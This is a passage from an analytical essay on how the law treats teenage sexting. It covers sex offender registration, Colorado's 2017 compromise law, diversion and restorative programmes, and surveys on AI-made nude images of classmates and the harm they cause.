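The reoffending rates are a poor guide to whether teenagers charged over sexting will do it again. Researchers count only offences that reach the authorities, and very little sexting does, so many of these teenagers could continue without appearing in the figures. It is more useful to ask whether they are likely to assault anyone. Nothing in this research suggests that a girl who sent her boyfriend a picture is more dangerous than boys who had assaulted somebody, about 97 in 100 of whom had no new sexual offence on record.

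A boy who spread a classmate's picture out of malice is closer to the boys in the studies, since he has harmed a particular person. But registration did not measurably stop boys with more serious offences from reoffending, so the research gives no reason to expect that it would stop him.

The findings on harm probably apply better to teenagers registered for sexting, because the duties, the public entry and the extra police attention do not depend much on why someone is registered. A child pornography offence may also look worse on a register than the act behind it, since a neighbour who reads "sexual exploitation of a child" will not picture a 16-year-old with a photograph of his girlfriend. But all the boys in the well-being survey were in treatment, and Letourneau notes that boys who offend sexually are more likely than other delinquents to have been sexually abused. A teenager without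 that history might cope better. No study appears to have compared registered sexters with unregistered ones, and there may be too few to study.

### Who was charged

Black teenagers are generally more likely than white ones to face formal charges and confinement in juvenile court, but it is unknown whether this was true for sexting. Walker acknowledges that few studies have looked directly at race in juvenile sex offender registration, and relies on related evidence. In Alabama, Black youths made up more than 40 per cent of the juveniles confined for sexual offences between 2001 and 2012, compared with about 32 per cent of the state's adolescents. Nationally, Black people make up 26.5 per cent of people on public registers and 13 per cent of the population. In experiments, people who read about a juvenile sex offence were more willing to support registration when the accused was Black.

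Sexting cases probably followed this general pattern too, particularly since the law left so much to individual judgment. But the figures mostly cover adults and in-person offences, so we can't use them to estimate how large any gap in sexting cases was.

The national police survey was too small to show whether arrests differed by race or sex. Its published percentages imply that only about 40 of its 675 cases were experimental cases with an arrest. If a quarter of those arrested were Black, the margin of error would run from about 12 to 38 per cent, which is consistent with either no disparity or a large one. Any breakdown by sex has the same problem. There seems to be no published count of sexting charges by sexual orientation, perhaps because police seldom record it.

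Individual cases show no consistent difference in how girls and boys were treated. In Pennsylvania in January 2009, prosecutors charged three girls with creating child pornography and three boys with possessing it. The Ohio boy received house arrest, while the girl wrote a paper. In Maryland, the state charged S.K. but neither of her friends. Girls did repeatedly face charges over pictures of themselves, because production and distribution charges fit the person who took and sent the picture. Any rule that treats the sender as an offender will affect girls this way wherever they send more of the pictures that come to light.

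The best-supported disparity is between prosecutors' offices. Fayetteville's handled far more cases than national rates would predict, while many others had never charged a juvenile over sexting. The same adjudication could also lead to sex offender registration in one state but not in another.

### Why registration mattered even when it was rare

Wolak and colleagues found that registration followed in only a few unusual cases, which is the best reply to critics who describe sexting as a route to the sex offender register. In 2009, registration was very unlikely for the typical teenager the police caught, even if a parent expected it.

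But a threat can affect a case even if nobody carries it out. Suppose a lawyer tells a 16-year-old's parents that she has a one in ten chance of a felony conviction that could put her on the register for decades. Most parents would accept a year of probation to remove that risk, even if they thought the charge was wrong. The Fayetteville couple accepted a deal of this kind, and in Tunkhannock all but three families signed up to Skumanick's programme. Lampe also found that prosecutors used felony charges to push teenagers into diversion. Registration may therefore be rare partly because the threat of it led families to accept these deals.

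Walker cites research by Letourneau's group which found that registration policy increased plea bargains in juvenile cases. Prosecutors may have been using the register to extract admissions, or offering a lesser charge to protect a boy from it. The second motive is kinder, but the teenager still admits to an offence that no court has tested. A lesser plea can also misdescribe the wrong, as when a boy who spread a girl's picture gets a record for contributing to delinquency. The cases show that this bargaining happened in sexting prosecutions, but there are no figures on how many teenagers pleaded guilty for this reason.

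The outcome could be arbitrary for the few who did register. T.B. in Colorado had to register for conduct that the state had made a civil infraction by the time he lost his appeal. In Florida, an 18-year-old sent a naked picture of his 16-year-old girlfriend to her friends and family after an argument. According to NetFamilyNews, he was sentenced to five years' probation, and Florida law required him to register. He had harmed her and deserved punishment. But he was legally an adult, so none of the limits on juvenile registration applied to him, and he went on the same list as adults who had abused children.

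## Did lesser offences and diversion work better?

Michael Rourke, the district attorney of Weld County, Colorado, called the felony charge for sexting the "thermonuclear option". In *DA*, a notice to parents about a new state law, Rourke (2017) wrote that his office rarely used the charge because of the penalties, which included sex offender registration. Colorado prosecutors had to choose between a punishment many of them thought excessive and no charge at all. Prosecutors in other states faced a similar choice, and legislators began to create lesser offences for minors.

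Most of those laws had passed by April 2017, when Eyl (2017), in *Two Bills Demonstrate the Difficulty in Legislating Teen Sexting*, counted 25 states with a specific law. Hinduja and Patchin (2019), in *State Sexting Laws*, listed 26, and the latest count from their Cyberbullying Research Center, in July 2022, was 27.

In the 2019 list, 12 states allow diversion, 17 have misdemeanour penalties and seven have felony penalties. Louisiana set a fine of $100 to $250 and up to ten days in jail for a first offence, while New Jersey lets first-time offenders in less serious cases take an education course. Colorado's 2017 act combines nearly all the milder options, and the legislature's records show what each side wanted from it.

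### Colorado's compromise

In late 2015, more than 100 students at Cañon City High School were found to have shared some 300 explicit pictures. Prosecutors charged none of them, according to Colorado Public Radio's *So Your Kid's Been Caught Sexting. Now What?* The next year a bill to create a misdemeanour for sexting failed by a single committee vote.

Two rival bills followed in 2017. Prosecutors backed one that made all sexting by minors an offence, with a lower penalty for some willing exchanges. Victims' groups and defence lawyers backed the other, which left willing exchanges between teenagers of similar age out of the criminal law. Eyl, who worked at a children's law centre, had helped to draft it. At a hearing in April, the Cañon City superintendent supported both bills because he wanted something between no punishment and a felony, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill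 Summary for HB17-1302* (2017). The legislators chose the second bill but made willing exchange a civil infraction, a breach of the law that is not a crime.

The table shows the penalties in the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 17-1302* (2017), which took effect in January 2018.

| What the minor did | Classification |
|---|---|
| Sent a picture showing only himself or herself to someone who wanted it, or kept one that the sender had willingly provided | Civil infraction, with a class or a fine of up to $50 |
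| Kept a picture of somebody without that person's permission | Petty offence, or class 2 misdemeanour for ten or more pictures of at least three people |
| Passed on or posted a picture of somebody else without permission, or sent an unwanted picture of himself or herself that distressed the recipient | Class 2 misdemeanour |
| Passed on or posted pictures in order to threaten or distress the person shown, after an earlier case, or of at least three people | Class 1 misdemeanour |

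These offences apply only if the other person is at least 14 or less than four years younger than the accused. According to Rourke, the heaviest penalty is 18 months in a youth facility and a $5,000 fine. Legislators have since extended the offences to simulated pictures.

Colorado's classification depends on what the teenager did to somebody else, which child pornography law largely ignores. Eric Gray's picture would be a misdemeanour there if it distressed the woman who received it.

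The act protects teenagers who did not choose to be involved. Someone who receives a picture without the subject's permission commits no possession offence if, within 72 hours of first seeing it, they take reasonable steps to delete it or report it to the police or a school police officer. A minor who was coerced, threatened or intimidated has a defence to all the charges. Victims qualify for compensation and support services. Eyl and others had objected that an earlier bill could cut off a girl's access to these if prosecutors charged her too.

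A judge cannot jail a teenager for the infraction or issue an arrest warrant, even if the teenager ignores the citation. In posting cases the judge must have the offender assessed for restorative justice, a process in which offender and victim meet, or communicate through a mediator, to agree how to repair the harm. The act also encourages district attorneys to offer diversion for a first offence. All records of the case, including those held by other agencies, must be expunged within 42 days of the end of the sentence or programme.

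The act also required the state's school safety centre to write a model lesson by June 2018 explaining the law, including the 72-hour rule. Teenagers cannot use that rule if they have never heard of it, so the lesson may matter as much as the defence.

The infraction oddly covers only pictures that show the sender alone. On the wording of the act, it would not protect a couple who photographed themselves together, as A.H. and her boyfriend did in Florida, from the felony charge. Legislators cannot have thought that two 16-year-olds in one picture were more dangerous than the same two in separate pictures.

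### Cases before and after the act

Colorado's published figures do not show clearly whether the act brought more teenagers to court or fewer. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2017) on the prosecutors' bill reports 28 juvenile convictions in three years before the act for sexual exploitation of a child, the felony, and another 15 for criminal invasion of privacy, a misdemeanour that prosecutors could sometimes use instead. The same staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) on a later bill reports 107 cases filed under the new offences between 2021 and 2024, or about 36 a year.

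The rise from 43 to 107 may not be a real increase, because the first figure counts convictions and the second counts filings. If four in ten of the earlier filings had ended in a conviction, there would have been about 107 filings in the earlier period too. The earlier convictions may also include cases unrelated to sexting, such as a boy with abuse pictures of small children.

A better comparison would also need felony cases after 2018. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-288* (2025) had no juvenile data, so it could not report how many minors courts had sentenced under the new offences. Colorado's legislators had foreseen this problem and wanted courts, district attorneys and school officers to track the offences charged, diversion and class attendance. They also ordered a review after two years.

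The filings at least show that the act did not lead to mass prosecution. Colorado has roughly 440,000 people aged 12 to 17. If 14 per cent of them have sent a naked or semi-naked picture, as in the 2019 national survey, there is about one filing a year for every 1,700 teenagers who have done so. Rourke had warned parents that school officers' calls to the police "could be ringing off the hook". Either there were fewer calls than he feared, or police and prosecutors dealt with most of them outside court.

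### Two other ways to spare the sender

In 2019, Washington's legislators changed the wording that the *Gray* ruling had relied on. The offence for minors now covers sexual pictures of "another minor", so minors who send pictures of themselves do not commit it. Passing on a picture of someone aged 13 or over is a misdemeanour or a gross misdemeanour, depending on how explicit it is, but passing on a picture of a child aged 12 or younger remains a felony.

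Washington's approach is simpler than Colorado's and kinder to victims. A girl in Washington can report that a boy has spread her picture without admitting to any offence of her own, while in Colorado she still has to admit to an infraction. A $50 fine is far less frightening than a felony, but a 15-year-old who has heard only that sexting is illegal may not know the difference. The drawback is that Washington has no ready-made reason to make a teenager who sends pictures willingly take a class, though schools can still teach one. Prosecutors would now have to charge Gray's conduct as harassment, which describes it better.

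England has left the offence unchanged and relies on the police to record sexting cases and close them under a code called Outcome 21. The College of Policing, the professional body for English police, advises officers to use the code only for cases without signs of exploitation, malice, grooming, payment or extensive sharing. These criteria resemble the distinctions Wolak and her colleagues drew between experimental and aggravated cases.

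Outcome 21 avoids a court case, but the teenager does not know in advance whether an officer will use it. The entry also stays on police systems. If he later applies to work with children, a senior officer can decide to disclose it in an enhanced background check, though this is unlikely. Colorado gives teenagers an automatic right to expungement, which seems much safer than relying on a senior officer's discretion.

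### Classes for teenagers caught sexting

The evidence on sexting classes is thin. Beck, Richie and colleagues evaluated the Social Media & Sexting Intervention Program in two Wisconsin counties. In its first year, school police officers and courts referred 66 adolescents, and 61 took part. The researchers tested the participants' knowledge and attitudes before and after the course and described the results as "educationally promising".

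A test given right after a course mostly measures whether pupils paid attention. The researchers had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much teenagers would have learned anyway from being caught, and they did not measure whether anyone sexted again or passed on a picture. They also argue that the programme protects adolescents from an overly punitive justice system. That is true of teenagers the courts would have punished, but some of those whom school officers referred might otherwise have received only a warning.

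Colorado's best-known course, Sexting Solutions, began in the district that covers Jefferson and Gilpin counties. It lasted five weeks and cost $250. Cheryl Kosmerl, the clinical therapist who designed it, taught boys and girls separately for part of the course. The boys' sessions emphasised empathy, and the girls' sessions emphasised how to recognise a healthy relationship. At the end, the teenagers explained to their parents and to prosecutors how and why they had sexted. Colorado Public Radio reported that 148 teenagers had taken the course in its first three years and that, as far as the district knew, none had reoffended.

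This clean record is weak evidence that the course worked. At the national rates for 2008 and 2009, police dealt with about one case a year for every 300 teenagers who had made an explicit picture. If all 148 had carried on sexting as before, the district would have expected to hear about one of them roughly every two years, so a useless course would have produced much the same record. Families did value the course. One 15-year-old boy said it had "saved my butt", and his father thought the final presentations showed real reflection, but the family had just escaped a felony charge.

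Testing such a course properly would not be very hard. Researchers could randomly assign half the teenagers to start at once and half to wait six months, then ask both groups anonymously whether they had sent or forwarded a picture since. If 60 per cent of those waiting and 40 per cent of those who had taken the course said yes, about 95 teenagers in each group would be enough to detect the difference by the usual standards. Kosmerl told legislators in April 2017 that more than 200 teenagers had been through her programme.

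It is also unclear what such a course should teach. Amy Hasinoff, who studies sexting at the University of Colorado Denver, objected that Sexting Solutions taught only abstinence, when many teenagers will sext regardless. Hasinoff would also teach them how to reduce the risk. Kosmerl replied that even a careful sender is trusting someone else not to spread the picture. Both points are true, and a course could warn about misplaced trust while accepting that some teenagers will keep sexting.

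### What happens to young offenders kept out of court

The evidence on diversion is much better for juvenile offences in general. In a 2010 review, Anthony Petrosino and two colleagues pooled 29 randomised trials, with about 7,300 young people, that compared formal processing in the juvenile system with diversion or simple release. Formal processing did not reduce reoffending, and appeared to increase it slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of the diverted group reoffended, roughly 55 per cent of the formally processed group would. A larger 2013 review of 73 diversion programmes, by Holly Wilson and Robert Hoge, also favoured diversion.

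The average difference between diversion and court is modest, so diversion's strongest advantage may be that it does no worse while burdening the teenager much less.

Some restorative programmes have reported larger effects. *Restorative Justice Diversion* (Mendel, 2026), a report for the Sentencing Project, which campaigns for less imprisonment, cites controlled evaluations of victim-offender mediation in which reoffending was about a third lower. In Hennepin County, Minnesota, 18 per cent of youths referred to restorative diversion were rearrested, compared with 36 per cent of a group that went through juvenile court. In San Francisco, young people accused of felonies who took part in conferences were 44 per cent less likely to be rearrested within six months than those who were prosecuted.

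The Minnesota gap may be partly due to selection, because officials tend to offer conferences to young people they expect to do well. The San Francisco programme chose participants by lottery, which avoids this problem, but it involved fewer than 150 young people. Mendel acknowledges that some studies found no significant difference and a few found worse outcomes, and thinks the quality of preparation and mediation explains much of the variation.

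The Boulder County District Attorney's Office reports 9 per cent reoffending and 99 per cent victim satisfaction for its own restorative diversion programme. These figures need careful interpretation because the office excludes people whose risks or needs are too high for the programme and gives no comparison group.

None of these studies is specifically about sexting, but the most relevant finding comes from a 2017 meta-analysis cited by Mendel. It found that warnings and light measures worked better than restorative models for young people who faced their first charge or whom assessors judged low-risk. Most teenagers in experimental cases fit both descriptions. A restorative meeting also needs an identifiable victim, agreement on the essential facts, and an offender willing to take responsibility. When two teenagers have exchanged pictures willingly and nobody has shared them, there is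 no victim to meet. A boy who sent his ex-girlfriend's picture round the school is a much better candidate for a restorative meeting, and Colorado's legislators were right to attach that option only to posting.

### Catching more teenagers with a milder penalty

A milder penalty can make officials more willing to impose it, an effect criminologists call net-widening. In 2008 and 2009, police arrested somebody in 18 per cent of the experimental cases they saw. Suppose a minor offence became available and police cited teenagers in half of the other 82 per cent. Out of every 100 cases, 18 would be treated more leniently than before, and 41 that had previously ended without a sanction would end with one.

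Officials knew that lesser offences could bring more young people into the justice system. In a fiscal analysis of a sexting bill, the Ohio Legislature expected the bill to reduce felony cases but also to create costs for sanctioning "additional persons". In Colorado, Rourke told parents that schools would have "no other choice but to contact law enforcement" after the new law took effect. Tom Raynes, who led the state's District Attorneys' Council, suggested at the 2017 hearing that the existing law might be enough if prosecutors concentrated on diversion.

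However, diversion alone can bring more teenagers into the justice system. The district that ran Sexting Solutions has about a tenth of Colorado's population. It put 148 teenagers through the course in about three years, while courts across the state convicted 43 juveniles of the two relevant offences over the same period. The district's prosecutors may have been unusually active, and some of the 148 would certainly have faced charges without the course, but it seems very unlikely that most would have been convicted. The 15-year-old's father went to the school's police officer expecting the school to handle the matter, but the officer sent the case to the district attorney.

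How much this matters depends on what the teenagers get from it. A free class that leaves no record is a small burden, and it may reach a girl whose boyfriend is pressuring her. Five weeks, $250 and a warning about the sex offender register are a larger burden, especially for a poor family. The trials also give little reason to think low-risk teenagers benefit from more official attention. The father thought every pupil should take the course at school, which would spread the benefit without treating anyone as a suspect.

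### Pressure to admit an offence

Diversion programmes usually require an admission. In Larimer County, Colorado, a juvenile must be willing to accept responsibility, and a parent must support taking part, according to the Larimer County District Attorney's *Juvenile Diversion*. Requiring an admission makes sense when a boy has hurt someone, since he can hardly repair the harm while denying it, but less sense when the charge he would avoid might fail in court.

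The worst feature of the offer is the threat that comes with it. In Denver7's *A Jefferson County program is helping give teens who are caught sexting*, a father whose 14-year-old son took the course said the sheriff's office had told him "the deal is off if you get a lawyer". This is his recollection, but no family should have to accept an offer on those terms, because a lawyer could have told him whether the pictures met the legal definition at all.

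Colorado's act only partly prevents prosecutors from threatening minors with a felony. A minor whose conduct amounts only to the infraction or the petty offence of possession cannot be prosecuted under the felony clauses on making, distributing and possessing such pictures. A minor accused of posting has weaker protection. A prosecutor who charges the misdemeanour cannot also charge the felony for the same picture, but he can still mention the felony before he decides what to charge. Eyl had raised this objection to the prosecutors' bill, and it applies to the compromise too. Guaranteeing families the chance to consult a lawyer before accepting diversion would help more than adjusting the penalties further.

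The act also reduces the harm from a mistaken admission. If the court and every agency erase their records within 42 days, an innocent boy who agreed to take a class loses some time and money but should not have to explain it to an employer.

### Whether willing senders should commit any offence

Raana Simmons of the Colorado Coalition Against Sexual Assault told Westword that "consent is not criminal". Colorado allows two 17-year-olds to have sex, so Simmons saw no reason to punish them for exchanging pictures. Prosecutors compared sexting with drinking and drug use, which the law also bans for teenagers, partly to protect them.

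The comparison is only partly fair, because a girl who reports a shared image has to describe something intimate that her classmates have been sent, while a girl who reports a stolen beer does not. Any offence for the sender, even a civil one, deters her from reporting, and her evidence matters most. However, the legal scholar Leary warned in the Washington Examiner's *Outdated state laws don’t address common practice of teenage sexting* that nobody can tell from an image alone whether it is the product of abuse, and that someone has to investigate how it was made.

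Possible coercion is a good reason to ask questions, but police and social workers can do that without accusing the person who may have been coerced. A girl is more likely to answer honestly if she doesn't risk being charged. Colorado gives coerced minors a defence, but it helps them only after they have been accused. Washington's exemption therefore seems the better rule for willing exchanges between teenagers of similar age.

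### Victims' choices and serious abuse

A victim may agree to a restorative meeting because a judge or school expects her to. Colorado's judges must tell her that a meeting is possible, but they must not consider her refusal when choosing another sentence. This protects her from feeling that the boy's punishment depends on her answer. Friends may still press her to let him off, and she may have to see him in class whatever she decides.

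Mendel reports that victims who take part in restorative conferences are much more satisfied than victims in ordinary court cases, and that several studies found improvements in their mental health. People who dread meeting the offender usually decline, so these results apply mainly to those who wanted a meeting. A mediator can also use a stand-in for the victim. For a leaked picture, the most useful result of a meeting may be an agreement to delete copies, name who received them and correct rumours, which is close to what Canadian police officers said teenage victims wanted. A court can order some of this too, but the boy is more likely than anyone else to know where the picture went.

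Some victims' advocates had the opposite worry, that the worst offenders would escape with a minor penalty, according to Complete Colorado, a local news site. The act partly addresses this concern. A 17-year-old with pictures of a 10-year-old is outside its age limits and still faces the felony. A minor who posts a classmate's picture can also face the felony, at the district attorney's discretion, as Denver7's *Colorado lawmakers reach compromise on teen sexting bill* reported.

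The thresholds for less extreme cases are harder to defend. A boy who keeps nine pictures of nine girls without their permission commits the same petty offence as a boy who keeps one. Someone who threatens to post a girl's picture but never does so has not committed the posting offence, though the threat may frighten her into sending more. Prosecutors would have to charge him under general extortion or harassment laws. The threat is often the main harm to a victim of sextortion, and a law written mainly around sending and posting pictures can miss it.

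## How does an AI-made nude of a classmate differ from a shared photo?

Colorado's scale of offences starts with a willing exchange of photos. An AI-made nude normally involves no such exchange, because a boy can make one without a girl's knowledge from a photo she posted for her friends. The sexting cases are useful only as far as the two acts are alike, which depends on how often teenagers make AI nudes, why they make them and what happens to the people shown.

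### How common AI-made nudes are

Thorn has twice asked young Americans whether anyone had made a fake nude of them. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6 per cent of 1,200 respondents aged 13 to 20 said yes, and the share was the same among those under 18. In *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), which covers 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 at the end of 2025, 4 per cent said yes. The drop could be due to chance.

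*Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,314 teenagers by the American children's media charity Common Sense Media, indirectly gives a similar figure. It found that 44 per cent had seen sexual content they believed was AI-made, and 11 per cent of those had seen themselves in it. That is about 5 per cent of all the teenagers surveyed, though some may have made the picture themselves.

UNICEF, working with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, surveyed children in 11 countries. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children in those countries said someone had turned pictures of them into sexual fakes in the past year. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25.

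Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, found that 55 per cent of American teenagers had made an AI nude, often of themselves, and that 36 per cent had appeared in one without their consent. These figures differ greatly from those in the other studies.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2025 report | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 | Somebody had ever made a fake nude of them | 6% |
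| Thorn, 2026 report | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 | The same | 4% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 | They had seen AI-made sexual content showing themselves | About 5% |
| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 per country | Somebody had made a sexual fake of them in the past year | Up to 4% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Somebody had made a naked AI image of them without consent | 36% |

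Steel's method probably explains most of the gap. Parents could read the whole questionnaire before deciding, and only 967 of the 9,098 who saw the form agreed. If none of the other parents' children had been victims, the true rate would be 36 per cent of about a tenth, or roughly 4 per cent. That assumption is too extreme, but it shows how much the refusals could matter. More than a quarter of the 936 children who went on to the survey gave an age outside 13 to 17. Steel excluded them, but their presence suggests that the panel did not always reach the intended children.

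UNICEF used the best sampling method, because interviewers visited households chosen to represent each country. But its figures cover a single year, and the rate varies too much between countries to apply to the United States. Although Thorn and Common Sense Media recruited from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, their results agree, so 4 to 6 per cent is a reasonable estimate for American teenagers who know that a fake of them exists. That estimate leaves out the many victims who will never find out. Strangers also made some of the pictures it counts, because Thorn did not ask who had made them.

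Surveys that ask whether people have heard of such images produce higher figures but are weaker evidence of how common the images are. He and Billen (2025) cite a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, in which 15 per cent of students and 11 per cent of teachers had heard of an AI-made nude of somebody connected with their school. A single incident in a school of 1,000 pupils could lead several hundred people to say yes. In Britain, 13 per cent of teenagers had some experience of such images, but according to Quinn's *Teens Now Fear Deepfakes More Than Real Nudes*, this included seeing one online or knowing somebody who had used a nudify tool.

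Press reports, by contrast, undercount cases. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, and *Wired* mapped the school cases that journalists had reported and found 88 incidents in 28 countries, involving more than 640 children. UNICEF's total is almost 2,000 times as large. A case appears on the map only if a school, parent or police force lets it become public, and many of the articles did not say how many pupils were involved. The map is good evidence of what happens in an incident but not of how often incidents occur.

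Almost all the cases reported in the press involve girls, but in Thorn's later survey 5 per cent of boys and 2 per cent of girls said somebody had made a fake nude of them. These percentages represent only about 16 boys and seven girls. Boys may also be more likely to find out about a fake, because friends show it to them as a joke or a blackmailer sends it. Criminals who use sexual pictures to extort money mostly target teenage boys, and some now use fakes.

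### Who makes them, and why

In both Thorn surveys, 2 per cent of respondents admitted making a fake nude of somebody else. Common Sense Media's figure is 8 per cent (11 per cent of boys and 4 per cent of girls), but it includes AI-made sexual content of any kind, such as pictures of celebrities or fictional characters. The policy group CDT (2024), whose survey He and Billen cite, found that students were both the main perpetrators and the main victims in American schools.

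The most detailed information on people who make these images comes from just 24 people in Thorn's first survey, some of them adults. About three-quarters had made pictures of women or girls, and 36 per cent had made one of a minor. Their motives included sexual curiosity, pleasure, revenge and pressure from friends. A 15-year-old boy wanted "to see what it would look like", and a 14-year-old boy said he had done it to get back at people who had bullied him.

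Sixty-five per cent of respondents had shared a picture, and 30 per cent had shared one with people at their school. Twenty-seven per cent said they had never shown anyone. With so few respondents, the true share who keep the pictures to themselves could be from about 13 to 47 per cent. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, an interview study of Australian adults, all ten perpetrators had both made and shared images. But the study sought people with direct experience of this abuse, and someone who deletes a picture after a minute may not think of himself as having that experience.

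*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) argues that these tools turn a thought that would otherwise stay private into something a teenager can send to other people. A 15-year-old who imagines a classmate undressed doesn't harm her or break a law, but he can now, with almost no effort, make an image that harms her and is illegal.

### Harm to the person in the picture

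Individual accounts describe serious harm. The parents of one American girl told a newspaper that she had become reclusive and was afraid to go to the grocery store in case other customers had seen the images. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* describes an Iowa student, one of about 50 targeted by boys, who eventually switched to online schooling because she could not bear the way the boys looked at her in the corridors.

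No study appears to have compared teenagers shown in AI-made nudes with teenagers whose real pictures leaked. Ó Ciardha and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the fakes cause a distinct pattern of trauma. The closest thing to a comparison is a question that Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, asked teenagers for *The new face of digital abuse* (2024). Fifty-five per cent thought it would be worse for somebody to create and share a fake nude of them than to share a real one. Children told the charity they feared that a fake could be made without their knowledge or by a stranger. Girls also feared that a teacher or parent would think the picture was real.

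Most of these teenagers were comparing two things they had only imagined. A girl who has never sent a nude picture may find the fake more frightening because only the fake could happen to her. She may also mean that it would be more unfair, not that she would suffer longer. The answers still show that teenagers don't regard a fake as a lesser form of the same abuse.

In Thorn's first survey, 84 per cent of respondents thought fake nudes harmed the person shown, and the other 16 per cent thought they did not or that it depended. Those who saw no harm most often gave the reason that the picture was not real. One 16-year-old girl thought the panic would end "as soon as everyone knows it's a deepfake". She has a point, because an adult can truthfully tell a school that a deepfake is fake, which nobody can do for a girl whose real picture has spread.

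A victim can say that an image is fake, but this helps only if people believe it. In Thorn's later survey, 13 per cent of teenagers were unsure whether they had ever seen a fake nude of another young person, and the figure was higher among those who had been shown someone's leaked picture. Telling pupils that an image is fake may also encourage them to think it doesn't matter. Of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who had seen AI-made sexual content, 23 per cent agreed that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt", though that question was not about classmates.

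### An ordinary photograph is enough

A girl whose nude photo leaks has usually taken it herself and trusted someone with it, but a girl can appear in an AI-made nude without having done anything. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by To Vima, the technology needed hundreds or thousands of photos of a person when it appeared around 2015, and now needs only one. That photo can be a team picture or one that someone takes across a classroom.

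The standard warning against sending nude pictures therefore doesn't protect a girl from a fake, because someone else decides whether to make it. The nearest equivalent would be to tell her not to post photographs at all. In Common Sense Media's survey, two-thirds of teenagers worried about appearing in a fake, and 14 per cent of those who worried had stopped posting pictures of themselves completely. This is a large sacrifice, and it doesn't stop a classmate from photographing her with a phone and using that picture instead.

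A company also supplies the means of making an AI nude. Phone cameras have many legitimate uses, so no one seriously blamed their manufacturers for sexting, but a nudify tool has one purpose. Of the 24 people in Thorn's survey who had made such images, 70 per cent had downloaded an app from their device's app store. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, use a 2023 case from Almendralejo, Spain, to show the consequences. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so no safety setting on their own phones or accounts could have helped them. Controls on the boys might have, as might a tool that blocked attempts to undress a real child.

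### No willing exchange

Two 16-year-olds could in theory agree to make fake nudes of each other, and some teenagers make them of themselves. Steel found a good deal of consensual use and suggests a legal exception for teenagers of the same age. The exception seems right even if his figures are too high, because a girl who alters her own photo has wronged nobody, just like a girl who takes a nude photo of herself. But the tools appeal largely because they let someone make a nude of a classmate without asking her.

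About a third of the sexting cases in the national police survey counted as experimental, but hardly any case involving an AI-made nude of a classmate would. The worst mistake in the sexting prosecutions was charging girls who had photographed themselves, which has almost no equivalent when the nude is made with AI. The greater risk is that prosecutors will treat all makers as equally guilty because they have all done something wrong.

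It is harder to say when the harm begins with an AI-made nude than with a shared photo. Making a self-produced image harms nobody, but passing it on is wrong. A boy who makes a fake nude wrongs the girl as soon as he makes it, because he has used her face in a sexual picture she would never have agreed to. However, she cannot feel humiliated by a file she does not know about, and if he deletes it she may never be harmed as the Iowa student was. While he keeps it, a thief, a hacker or a friend who picks up his phone could find it. Making the picture should therefore be an offence, but a much smaller one than sending it round the school.

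### One maker and many victims

A boy can leak real nude pictures only of girls who have taken them. In the 2024 survey by Finkelhor and colleagues, 23 per cent of young people had sent a sexual picture as minors. At that rate, perhaps 23 girls in a year group with 100 girls would have sent one, and in practice he could get pictures only of the few who had trusted him or his friends. With a nudify tool he can make pictures of all 100 in an afternoon. The Iowa case, which had about 50 victims, would be very difficult to repeat with real photographs.

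A few minutes of carelessness that might once have produced a single victim can now affect most of a class. Having many victims also changes the nature of the incident. Girls who appear in the same set of pictures can support one another, and no one can plausibly say that all of them brought it on themselves. But they still have to sit in class with the boys responsible and with everyone who looked.

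### Whether fear of the law might work better here

The threat of prosecution probably deterred few teenagers from sexting, partly because refusing meant disappointing a boyfriend or girlfriend. A boy who decides not to make a fake nude faces no such pressure, except perhaps from friends egging him on. Most teenagers also know the law. According to Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), only one in five thought it was legal to make a fake nude of somebody else.

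A boy who shares the pictures is also more likely to be discovered, because he has more victims. In Thorn's first survey, 34 per cent of victims told a parent or another trusted relative. If ten girls find out about a set of pictures and each has a 34 per cent chance of telling, there is about a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. Friends influence one another, so the real figure may be lower, but it must be well above 34 per cent.

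A boy who keeps the pictures to himself has much less to fear. The United States has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If 2 per cent of them have made a fake nude of somebody, and 36 per cent of those have made one of a minor, then about 150,000 have made one of a minor. Even if all 88 incidents on Indicator's map had happened in the United States and each had involved three boys, only about one in 600 of these teenagers would have been part of a public case. The estimate is crude because the 36 per cent comes from 24 people and police will have dealt with some cases quietly. It still suggests that the weak deterrence found with sexting applies to making a picture in private, and less to spreading it, though nobody seems to have tested either idea.

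### A victim with nothing to confess

A girl in an AI-made nude, unlike S.K. in Maryland, can describe everything that happened without admitting to an offence. She therefore does not have the strongest legal reason that victims of sexting have to stay silent.

Many victims stay silent anyway. Among teenagers in Thorn's first survey, 72 per cent of those who had never been victims expected to tell a parent or trusted adult, but only 48 per cent of victims had done so. Across all ages, the share of victims who had gone to the police was 32 percentage points lower than the share of non-victims who expected to. The survey included only 82 victims, and people are poor at predicting what they would do. Still, the results suggest that fear of prosecution is not the main obstacle, since victims of fakes have little reason to fear it.

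When Common Sense Media asked what would make teenagers more likely to tell an adult about AI-made sexual content, 59 per cent said knowing the adult would understand and 53 per cent said knowing the adult would not blame them. Nearly half wanted to know they could keep their devices. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that fear of what will happen to a classmate or friend may also keep students quiet, as with leaked pictures.

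A girl who reports a fake may still have reason to fear the law. Police may ask to see her phone and find a real nude picture she once sent, as officers found the couple's pictures in Fayetteville. Exempting girls who send pictures of themselves, as Washington did, would therefore make it safer for victims to report fakes too. A classmate who saves the images to show a teacher also takes a legal risk, because a set showing ten girls is too large for the federal defence that protects people who promptly report what they have.

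### Registration and the number of pictures

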